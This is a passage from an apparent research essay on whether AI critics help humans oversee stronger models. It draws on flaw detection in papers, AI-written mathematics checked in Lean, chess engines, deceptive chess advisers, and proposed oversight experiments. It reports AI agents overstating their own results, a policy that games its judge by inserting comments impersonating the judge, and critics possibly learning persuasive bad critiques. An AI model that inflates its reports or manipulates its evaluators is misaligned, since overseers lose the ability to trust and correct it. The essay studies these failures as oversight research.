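Organising the work into stages raised detection by 21 percentage points without a more capable model, but the final review still missed 36% of the flaws. In the significance row, the responsible stage identified 53% of the flaws, but only 45% appeared explicitly in the final review. An assistant can therefore leave out some flaws it has detected when it condenses its findings, and developers should be able to fix this more easily than a lack of knowledge.

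No people reviewed these altered papers, so the test can't show whether the AI would have caught flaws that experts miss. A study of clinical trial reports by Brian and colleagues (2026) comes closer. According to a Russian-language news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), the researchers tested 15 language models on papers from an earlier experiment with 607 human reviewers. To make sure the models weren't relying on memory, they added trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. The models found 53% to 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for the human reviewers. The best model, Opus 5.5, found 99% of the serious errors. Average reviewing times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

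Two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews. They worked from a fixed answer key, so they had less room to favour AI reviews than GPT-5.5 had in King and Worthington's comparison. The difference between 27% and 99% is also far too large for lenient scoring to explain. But the human figure comes from the earlier experiment, whose reviewers may have worked under different conditions. The reported results also leave out false alarms, which matters because a reviewer who lists every conceivable weakness will find most planted errors. Li agrees that spotting errors is a strength of AI but thinks the set-up has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

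For assisted oversight, the most important number is missing: the share of these errors that people would have confirmed after an AI pointed them out. Suppose reviewers find 27% alone, the assistant finds those and another 72%, and the reviewers confirm 60% of the additional ones. Their detection rate with help is

27% + 0.6 × 72% = 70%

If reviewers confirm all the flaws the assistant points out, the share of flaws caught is 99%, but if they confirm only a fifth, it is 41%. Even with a very capable assistant, reviewers can therefore miss few flaws or many, depending on who they are. A trained reviewer should be able to confirm most of the common errors in clinical trials, such as biased assignment of patients to groups, by rereading the relevant passage, so an unfamiliar kind of error would be a better test of whether the help scales.

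### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

Mathematics tests expert judgment differently, because a proof is either valid or not, even if few people can follow it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on the affected construction.

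Sign errors suit critique very well because finding one can mean following a long calculation line by line, but a mathematician who is shown the line can often confirm the error in minutes. A Chinese-language account, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), describes the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics papers and notes that OpenAI attached an explanation to each. It doesn't specify whether a person reading unaided, an AI model, or a person following up a model's objection found the error. The episode therefore shows that somebody's checking worked quickly in one case, but not whether AI assistance made the difference.

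OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while another only updated a citation. Withdrawals and revisions together affected 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%, within three days. This figure counts only the problems people had found by then, so it isn't an estimate of how many papers are wrong. A low count could mean that nearly all the papers are sound or that few people had read them closely.

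OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 in the release are roughly one in eleven. Some process had to separate the successes from the failures, and as in training against an evaluator, mistakes it missed were more likely to be published than mistakes it caught. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, while a specialist might need weeks to check a difficult paper.

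Oversight by experts depends on their willingness to read what a model produces as well as their ability to follow it, and they may decline. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians criticised the release the day after it appeared, saying mathematicians hadn't asked for the work, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao shared the group's statement.

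### What computer-checked proofs leave to people

For many of the results, OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This helps an evaluator much more than a critique does, because the evaluator doesn't have to judge whether the checker's objections are sound. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the other papers without code are unreliable, because all three papers failed from a single error, and an error in one of the 722 papers, chosen at random, would have had a 55% chance of being in a paper without code.

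Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

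For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, proves a corollary from the paper but not the full conjecture. A reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could therefore trust parts of it that the computer hadn't checked.

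Someone who knows Lean can usually compare the formal statement with the paper easily, so the expert only has to read a few lines instead of following a whole proof. This may save less work at the edge of mathematics. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library lacks. The AI company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 crucial lines. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions.

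The author considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already accept, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the formal version false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning is less reassuring for an open problem. If a model proves a conjecture that nobody else could, a mistaken definition may have made the statement easier to prove, and people have to read the definitions to rule that out.

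Even running the check can take more computing power than an individual has. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By November 12, nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on many of OpenAI's Lean files, although the author had no reason to expect any to fail.

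About 400 of the papers had no Lean code when OpenAI released them. In its notes to the collection, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors and that the level of verification varied (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The papers without Lean code may also differ from the others in ways that affect how often they are wrong. Some may just not have been formalised yet, since OpenAI promised further formal versions, while others may rely on mathematics that is hard to express in Lean. In some cases, an attempt to formalise the proof could have stalled because the proof had a gap.

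As more of these proofs are formalised, they could provide ground truth for judging the reviewers. If mathematicians had recorded their verdicts on the papers beforehand, some with AI critics and some without, those verdicts could be checked against each new Lean proof or newly found gap. Nobody appears to have collected such verdicts, so the release is evidence of what models can prove and what Lean can check, but it can't be used to estimate how much AI critics help mathematicians.

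### When AI agents report on their own research

Most scientific results can't be checked in Lean, and a paper by an AI agent may describe experiments that the reader didn't see. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The researchers behind the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

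The rejections show that experts could still judge the agents' work inadequate, at least when they had spent months on the same question themselves. Overseers will rarely be that well prepared, and never for research beyond human ability. The study did not include reviewers who knew the field but not the answer, either with or without an AI critic. Such reviewers might also have rejected the papers, or the engineering might have impressed them. Kirgis and colleagues read the complete records of the agents' actions and found violated instructions and recurring mistakes, which an AI assistant with access to the same records could look for.

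In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI measured performance instead of relying on expert opinion. It asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

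Epoch AI could recognise the exaggeration because it had measured how well the methods worked. A reviewer who saw only the write-up would have had to judge the methods from the text, and a fluent account of a weak result can lead reviewers to accept it wrongly. An assistant that could rerun the experiments, or compare each claim with the recorded measurements, would have a good chance of exposing the exaggeration. But Epoch AI was testing whether models can do research, and it didn't ask reviewers to judge the write-ups without the measurements. It is unknown what share of reviewers would have believed the models, or how much an AI critic would have reduced that share.

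## Chess players advised by engines stronger than they are

Results are clearer in chess than in peer review, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. People have also worked for decades with chess programs, known as engines, that rate positions and recommend moves. Over about 25 years, engines went from useful assistants to advisers that no human player can match.

### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

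In June 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in the first match of Advanced Chess, in which both players use a computer during the game. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. The Independent reported at the time that they won two games each and drew two. Kasparov then won a play-off without computers. In the 1999 match, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1, and The Independent partly credited Anand's engine, Hiarcs 7.32.

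A 5–1 score corresponds to a lead of about 280 points under the Elo formula given earlier. Six games are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that computers had not made the players equal. Neither match included an engine playing by itself, so the matches can't show whether a player with an engine was better than the engine alone.

The first big freestyle tournament, held online in 2005, came closer to that comparison. Entrants could use any help, and the field included the powerful Hydra chess machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. Using three ordinary computers, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. Dobrov also had computers and the help of a colleague rated above 2600.

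Some of the grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points higher than the amateurs. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points lower would expect to score about one point in 317 games. Cramton and Stephen scored 62.5% in the final, which corresponds to a rating lead of 89 points. Four games are too few to measure that lead accurately, but they show that the engines had made up for most of the difference in human skill.

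In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners explain how they chose their moves. They usually picked two or three candidates, from experience or because several engines agreed on them. The partners analysed different lines and compared the engines' assessments, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew what kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge, and Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of engine games. In the third game of the final, nearly all their engines recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved the queen instead, because their opponent, Dobrov, would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns, and they won.

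Cramton later finished eighth in a qualifier for another freestyle event, among several specialists in the engine Rybka, according to ChessBase. So the first win was probably not just luck. But it is unclear how much the two amateurs added to their engines, because nobody entered Shredder or Fritz alone on the same computers.

### Correspondence chess after the engines improved

Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) generally allows them to use engines. Before engines were strong, the best players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, which ended in 1968, with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with 14 draws and two wins, one of them due to a clerical error (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*).

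Draws have become steadily more common. In *Correspondence Chess* (2015), the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel proposed a new scoring system to deal with a draw rate of 80–90%. A forum tally, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, records 119 draws in the 136 games of Edwards's championship final. One player lost 13 of the other 17 games, and excluding that player's games, 97% were draws.

In the next final, every game that the players completed was a draw. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports 126 draws and ten wins, all ten awarded because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, had died during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. Two of them were rated 2404 and 2508, according to a game record that Uski (2023) posted in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*. The Elo formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 65%, but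 they drew their game after 15 moves.

*Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between top-rated correspondence players end in draws. Elite grandmasters playing in person, without engines, draw just over 70% of their games, according to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026). At a 95% draw rate, a player who won every decisive game would score only 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 17 Elo points. A player with a 50-point lead is expected to score 57%.

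The draws have also narrowed the spread of ratings. A player rated 2600 should score 76% against one rated 2400, so the stronger player loses rating points with each draw. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of correspondence players rated above 2600 fell from 80 to 20, and the number above 2500 fell from 549 to 205. In 2023 the ICCF adopted a rating system designed by Glickman that accounts for draws becoming more likely as players get stronger.

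### Whether people still improve on the engine

The many draws show that one player with an engine is about as good as another, but they don't show that people no longer add anything. Two sides that make no serious mistakes usually draw, so a small human contribution may never change a result. The Spectator notes that matches between engines also produce few decisive games, so organisers of the main engine championship start games from unbalanced positions.

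Edwards gives examples of what people could once add to an engine's analysis. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left White a pawn ahead. But the players would have had bishops on squares of opposite colours, and Black could have blocked the extra pawn for good. Edwards saw this and moved a rook instead, reaching a winnable endgame. The engines hadn't searched far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart.

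Neural-network engines have removed much of this advantage. Edwards thinks the main remaining hope is to exploit small advantages through very long manoeuvres that leave the pawns mostly in place. He spent dozens of moves on such a plan against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final. He believed he could force the next pawn forward, but not within the 50 moves the rules allow without a capture or pawn move, and the game was a draw.

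In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards writes that people inspired and directed the new ideas and long manoeuvres in his recent games, and computers checked them. He denies that the best computer simply won the championship. His account is useful evidence of how he worked, but it doesn't show that an engine alone would have scored less. He won only two of his 16 games, one of them because of a clerical error, so human skill had very little room to affect the score.

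### Improving on an engine and judging its advice

AI-assisted oversight resembles a weak player using an engine's advice to judge a strong player's moves, not a person with an engine trying to beat the engine alone. An overseer doesn't have to improve a policy's work, just as a patient can turn down a bad treatment without being able to devise a better one. The draws in correspondence chess therefore don't show that people can't oversee stronger systems.

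A club player rated 1500 would score about one point in a thousand games against a grandmaster rated 2700. With an ordinary chess engine, the club player can still spot most of the grandmaster's serious mistakes by watching for sudden drops in the engine's assessment. The engine helps a great deal, but the player is only copying the verdict of an assistant stronger than the grandmaster.

The task is much harder if the policy is itself a top engine. A second copy of the same engine will usually rate the move highly, because it assesses the position in the same way. A different engine may prefer another move, and the club player then has to decide which engine to trust. Cramton and Stephen faced this problem in 2005. Their success suggests that people can learn to choose between engines far stronger than themselves. However, they had studied their engines extensively, and those engines had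 weaknesses that people could recognise.

When an engine rates a move as bad, it can show a line of moves to support that rating. If the move loses a bishop, even a weak player can play through the line and try other replies to see whether the bishop can be saved. Slight positional disadvantages are harder to confirm because their effects may take 30 moves to appear and depend on many possible replies, so a weak player has to take some of the engine's evaluations on trust.

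### Advisers who might be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess adviser, both far stronger than the player. One would give advice to help the player win, and the other would give deceptively bad advice to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which kind was giving the advice.

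Members of the forum LessWrong tried a similar idea with human advisers in just two games. Each player had three advisers, one honest and two dishonest, who could explain their suggestions and argue with one another. The players faced chess programs of moderate strength.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers | Rated roughly 1500–1600 | Rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
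| Result | Won | Lost |
| Judgment of the advisers | Gave 70% odds that one of the liars was honest | Identified both liars, after learning that there were two |

*Deception Chess* (2023) describes a first game in which the advisers were about 700 rating points stronger than the player, whose expected score against them was less than 2%. The organiser thought the opposing program played at about 1200–1300, so the expected score against it would have been around 9% for the player without advice and about 85% for an adviser playing alone. The player won, so the dishonest advisers failed to cancel most of the benefit of good advice, at least in that game.

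The dishonest advisers had made this easier than they intended. One had planned to gain the player's trust with good advice and betray it later, but the program played so badly that the game was decided before the betrayal. The same adviser also invented a danger to the player's queen to steer the player away from what seemed to be the best move. An engine later showed that the danger was real and that the lie had prevented a serious mistake, which the honest adviser had recommended.

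The winning player mostly judged the moves and paid less attention to who was lying. The player found this much easier than finding good moves unaided, which supports the advocates' view that evaluation is easier than generation. But the player also avoided moves that looked risky and rejected a strong sacrifice that the honest adviser had recommended. This caution kept out some bad advice, but it also led the player to reject good advice, much like a false alarm in oversight.

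In the second game, the honest adviser warned that a capture was a terrible blunder. The player was short of time and followed a dishonest adviser, taking a rook but losing the queen. The player became sure only afterwards that this adviser had been lying. Being unfamiliar with chess notation, the player also made some wrong moves. The gap in skill was so wide that the advisers could seldom discuss more than a move or two ahead, so they argued about general strategy instead, where the honest adviser found it harder to show why one plan was better.

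Sceptics would expect this from a wider capability gap, because the player couldn't follow the explanations that could have exposed the lie. But two games can't establish a trend, especially as the players, advisers and opponents all differed. Time pressure and confusion over notation may have mattered as much as the gap, although overseers of AI will also be rushed and confused at times. The advisers were also far from superhuman.

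### The wider record of people working with AI

Like chess players, people doing other tasks often find it hard to improve on a stronger machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as classifying images and detecting fake reviews.

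They express the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The comparison with the better of the two varied with the circumstances:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
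|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly above zero) |

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with AI scored 69%, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. When identifying birds in pictures, people alone scored 81% and people with AI scored 90%. The AI was wrong on 27 of every 100 pictures, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

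Approving AI output is more like choosing between options than creating something, and the capability gap means that AI outperforms its human overseers. Both conditions were associated with losses. However, the experiments measured overall accuracy, which can fall even if people catch a few serious mistakes that the AI misses. In the CriticGPT experiment, for instance, people working with the critic made fewer false claims than the critic alone, though they found no more bugs. Results in the meta-analysis also varied widely, and the experiments predate current models.

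Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this may be because most participants never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback.

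Reanalysing those papers, Berger and colleagues found that explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30 over the better of the human or the AI alone, though the interval included zero. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. But it fits the success of Cramton and Stephen, who had learned their engines' habits over many games. Participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment saw the right answer after every question, which may also help explain why they did better with the model than they or the model did alone.

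### How far the analogy with oversight goes

This kind of feedback is easy to get in chess but scarce in oversight. A player who follows bad advice can lose the game, look up the mistake and learn from it, while an overseer who approves a subtly flawed safety study may never discover the flaw. If people learn mainly from outcomes when to trust an assistant, practice on tasks with known answers could help, but only if the assistant makes similar mistakes on real oversight tasks.

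Developers build chess engines to win games rather than to please the people reading their advice, so an engine can misjudge a position but has no incentive to make a bad move look good. RLHF trains AI critics on people's opinions of their critiques, so critics can learn to make bad critiques persuasive. A chess player can safely copy the engine on almost every move, but an overseer who always copied the critic would have no protection if the critic were wrong or deceptive.

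Chess players and their engines also agree on the goal, which is to win or at least not lose. When people oversee a research plan or a policy proposal, they may disagree about which side effects matter, and a critic can't settle that by calculating further ahead. Even the dishonest advisers in the LessWrong games argued about moves whose value an engine could later assess.

The consequences of an error also differ. A chess player can tolerate an adviser that gives excellent advice in 99 games and ruins the hundredth, but the operators of a power station couldn't accept that record from an assistant checking their software.

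## Experiments that could decide the question

No study has yet improved both the policy and its critic while keeping the same kind of human evaluator. Saunders and colleagues came closest in 2022, but their evaluators only rated how helpful the critiques were. The experiments below would measure the evaluators' verdicts directly, using code as the example because hidden tests can supply much of the ground truth.

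### One pool of evaluators, several generations of models

Researchers could build a critic from each of three models that one developer released about a year apart. All three models would write programs for the same tasks, and hidden tests would identify the flawed programs. Programmers with similar experience, drawn from a single pool, would then review the programs in four arms.

| Arm | Who decides | What it adds |
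|---|---|---|
| No help | A programmer alone | Shows how the capability gap widens |
| Critic | A programmer with critiques from one of the three critics | Gives the assistance benefit |
| Critic alone | Nobody; the program passes if the critic reports no serious flaw | Shows whether the person improves on the critic |
| Expert | A specialist with ample time, on a sample of programs | Shows whether any person can still find the flaws |

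Three policies and three critics make nine pairings. Comparing policies reviewed with the same critic shows how much harder the flaws become to find, and comparing critics on the same policy shows how much more the later critics help. Pairing each policy with the critic from its own generation shows which change is larger.

If evaluators do almost as well with a critic one generation older than the policy, oversight doesn't have to rely on the newest and least understood model. People have had time to learn the older critic's faults, and it may share fewer blind spots with the new policy.

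The evaluators must stay the same because a better evaluator needs less help, as Elasky and colleagues found when they gave the same debates to a stronger judge. This experiment should also keep the proposer's answers identical across the formats it compares, as they did.

Experiments should randomly assign who gets help and from which critic, which the observational comparisons by Shi and colleagues did not do. Their budget also limited them to testing one form of help with Sonnet and another with Gemini, so they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the method or the model.

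Critics also need a fair share of computation. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report that they showed contractors pairs of programs for hard contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized model did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many programs to find one that worked, while each program got only one critique. Running every critic with two amounts of computation, one equal to the policy's, would show whether a weak result comes from the critic's limits or from too little computation.

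The expert arm's judgments can't serve as ground truth. In *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, a clinician identified the flaw in only 34% of the flawed medical solutions, compared with 80% for the best model. But the expert arm is still useful because it adds a second level of human skill. With a single pool of evaluators, the policy's ability and the capability gap rise together, so researchers can't tell which of them makes oversight harder.

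Small-scale training experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) suggest that a judge's own skill matters more than its lead over the policy it judges. A judge with 3 billion parameters and a large lead over a weak policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge with 7 billion parameters and a smaller lead over a stronger policy. But 12 combinations of policy and judge were too few to separate the effects of skill and lead statistically.

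This experiment could show whether critics have kept up with policies on one kind of work, for one kind of evaluator. None of the policies was trained to win these evaluators' approval, so the experiment can't show how such training would change the result.

### How many judgments it takes

The main question is whether the benefit of assistance shrinks from one AI generation to the next. Answering it requires measuring detection rates with and without assistance in each generation, which gives four rates. If each rate is near 50% and is based on n independent judgments of flawed programs, its variance is 0.25/n. The change in the benefit is calculated by adding and subtracting the four rates, so their variances add up to 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n, and the standard error is 1/√n.

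Suppose the benefit falls from 20 points to 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% test, the fall must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power):

2.8 / √n = 0.10, so n = 784

That is 784 judgments per cell and 3,136 in all. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take four times as many.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble one another because some people are more skilled or more suspicious than others. If each person makes m judgments in a single cell and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the total must grow by a factor of

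1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person makes 20 judgments, and judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1.95, to about 6,100 from some 300 people. Much of this increase can be avoided if each person reviews programs from both generations, in random order and without knowing which generation each program came from. A person's general skill then affects the results for both generations about equally and mostly cancels out of the comparison.

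Judgments of the same program are also correlated, so researchers should use as many different programs as possible. If only 10% of a policy's programs are flawed, researchers would need to test about 7,840 to find 784 flawed ones. This takes little effort for code, because hidden tests can identify the flawed programs, but it would take a great deal of effort for research papers.

Measuring false alarms also requires sound programs. Including as many sound programs as flawed ones doubles the number of judgments from 6,100 to 12,200. At 50 minutes each, the median time for a review in the CriticGPT experiment, these would take about 10,200 hours. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session they expected to last an hour, and at that rate the judgments would cost about $150,000. If experienced programmers cost $100 an hour, the total would be about $1 million. The full grid, with three unaided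 cells and nine assisted ones, would cost three times as much. A leading AI company could pay for this, but a university group would struggle to.

Collecting the required number of judgments is feasible, since Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 from 416 people, though on shorter tasks. Replacing the people with weaker models would save most of the money, but Carro and colleagues found that debates that helped people had mixed effects on model judges. Model judges are useful in a pilot for finding broken instructions and tasks that are far too easy, but the result itself has to come from human judges.

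### Evaluators who learn during the study

Reviewers improve with practice, and they learn which of a critic's complaints to ignore. If the study tests one generation each year as it comes out, their learning will look like a change in the models. The study should instead keep all the policies and critics available and test them together. If it has to wait for new releases, each round should include unseen programs from the first generation. A change in how well reviewers detect flaws in those programs unaided would show that the reviewers have changed.

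AI help can also affect how people work after it is withdrawn. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 221 people received one of three forms of AI support and later judged cases without it. On cases that depended on a hidden criterion, people who had received feedback were right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had received advice and 46% for those who had received advice with a confidence rating. The correct answer in all of these cases was "yes", and the feedback group did worse on the other cases, so it may only have become more inclined to say yes.

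For this reason, each participant should stay in either the assisted or the unaided arm. Carro and colleagues went further and gave each participant only one debate, so that nothing could carry over from an earlier one. Doing the same in the code study would require over 3,000 people instead of about 300, all of them new to the critic. A compromise is to train everyone on the same practice programs, show them the right answers afterwards, and then give no more feedback, since overseers in real use seldom get any.

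If researchers record each person's answer before and after the help, as Carro and colleagues did, they can measure how often help corrects a mistake and how often it causes one. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a first judgment to preserve people's independent corrections. But committing to an answer may change how people read the critique, so only a random half of the assisted group should give one before the help.

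The share of flawed programs also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If half the programs in the study are flawed, reviewers will be more alert than in a job where they see one flaw a month. The share should therefore be the same for every generation, and a smaller group of reviewers should work with a realistic share. If that share is 5%, reviewers must make 4,000 judgments to produce 200 of flawed programs, which is enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

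### Two copies of one model

An evaluator who catches more bugs doesn't necessarily train a better model. McAleese and colleagues assume that better detection leads to better policies, but note that critics may introduce consistent errors of their own, which training would then reinforce. They say the ideal test would compare the final policies from RLHF with and without critiques for the human contractors, but that this is expensive.

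The basic comparison uses two copies of the same model. People judge one copy's programs unaided and the other's with an AI critic, and each copy trains on the verdicts it received. Both copies get the same number of hours of human work, so the result reflects any time the critic adds or saves. After each round of training, people judge new programs, because verdicts on the old ones wouldn't cover any tricks the copies have learned since.

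Researchers then give both copies the same new tasks and look for flaws in the programs that the evaluators approved. Hidden tests will expose some of them. Security specialists who don't know which copy wrote a program can look for others, and so can another company's critic that took no part in the training. Each copy's programs should also go to both groups of evaluators. If people with a critic can easily see the flaws that the unaided group's copy has learned to hide, the critic is providing help that training hasn't yet defeated.

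A third copy, trained on the results of the hidden tests themselves, would show how much improvement was possible. Wang included a control of this kind. Training against AI judges did not detectably improve either of the two policies when they gave their single most likely answers. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could have been chance, so the control does not clearly show that the judges held it back.

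Kenton and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this one, with a weaker model as the judge. The critic helped only when it was trained along with the policy. In preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. An experiment with people should therefore update the critic between rounds, or it may underestimate how much assistance can help.

Their results also show why a model judge is an imperfect substitute for a human one. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. A person would probably notice this at once, so the policy would have to learn a different exploit.

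The number of training runs limits this experiment more than the number of programs does. Detecting a drop in hidden flaws from 6% of programs to 4% takes about 1,860 programs from each copy, which is easy. But two copies can also differ by luck, because training depends on random choices. If the share of hidden flaws varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the number of runs needed in each arm to detect a difference of 3 points is

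2 × (2.8 × 2 / 3)² ≈ 7

Seven pairs of runs with fresh human verdicts would be a very large project. Even with small models and automatic judges, Wang managed only two to four runs for each combination. A smaller version skips most of the training. The model writes many programs for each task, a reward model trained on the evaluators' verdicts scores them, and researchers keep the highest-scoring one. This shows which existing flaws evaluators miss under selection pressure, but the policy can't learn to produce new flaws because it isn't trained against the reward model.

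Another version would start both copies from a model with a known bad habit, such as adding a particular security hole whenever a program handles passwords. The evaluators wouldn't know about the habit, but researchers could check exactly whether it remained. If training on assisted verdicts removed it and training on unaided verdicts didn't, the critics would have helped remove a hidden flaw. Kenton and colleagues tried a milder form by instructing a policy to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and they left the study of habits acquired in training to later work.

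Comparing two copies shows whether assistance produces a better model, which is what developers need to know, but only for one generation at a time. To learn about scaling, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a stronger model and the same pool of people, and check whether critics still removed as large a share of the hidden flaws.

### Ground truth that nobody can reach early

Ground truth is sealed if neither the models nor the evaluators can find it until all verdicts have been recorded. Sealing it prevents a critic from recalling a known answer instead of finding the flaw, and prevents researchers from quietly dropping awkward cases.

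Unpublished results are the simplest source of test cases. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished research questions to test AI agents, and the same approach works for critics. A laboratory that has finished an experiment but not yet published it could ask reviewers, with and without a critic, to judge several AI-written predictions of the result. However, few such results are available, and each can be used only once.

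Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, when mathematicians formalise a proof or users report bugs. Researchers who collect verdicts before then should set a closing date and include every case that meets criteria chosen at the start. But the cases that resolve in time may be unrepresentative, since deep errors can take longer to surface than shallow ones. A program with no reported bugs after a year may still have undiscovered ones.

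Experimenters know from the start where planted flaws are, but these flaws may differ from a model's own mistakes. Testing both kinds would show whether results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones. If critics improve detection of planted flaws by 25 points and of natural ones by 10, the planted result is too optimistic, and the difference should be measured again in each generation. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle bugs, which would let the planted flaws become harder as the policies improve. Their contractors screened planted bugs against a critic, which puts that critic at a disadvantage, so no critic in the comparison should help choose the flaws.

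Recchia and colleagues offer a starting set of more than 2,000 solutions and arguments, containing both mistakes that models made naturally and flaws that experts wrote. The set is public, so newer models may have trained on it, which would make it better suited to a pilot than to the final test.

The answer key can also be wrong. While running debates about programs, Elasky and colleagues found that some tests in an established coding benchmark didn't match the written task. If an evaluator reports a flaw that isn't in the answer key, researchers should set the case aside and have someone settle it by running the program. That person shouldn't know which arm of the study the report came from. This will keep some real flaws from being counted as false alarms, but every version of the study will still miss flaws that no test exposes and nobody notices.

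### Thresholds to fix in advance

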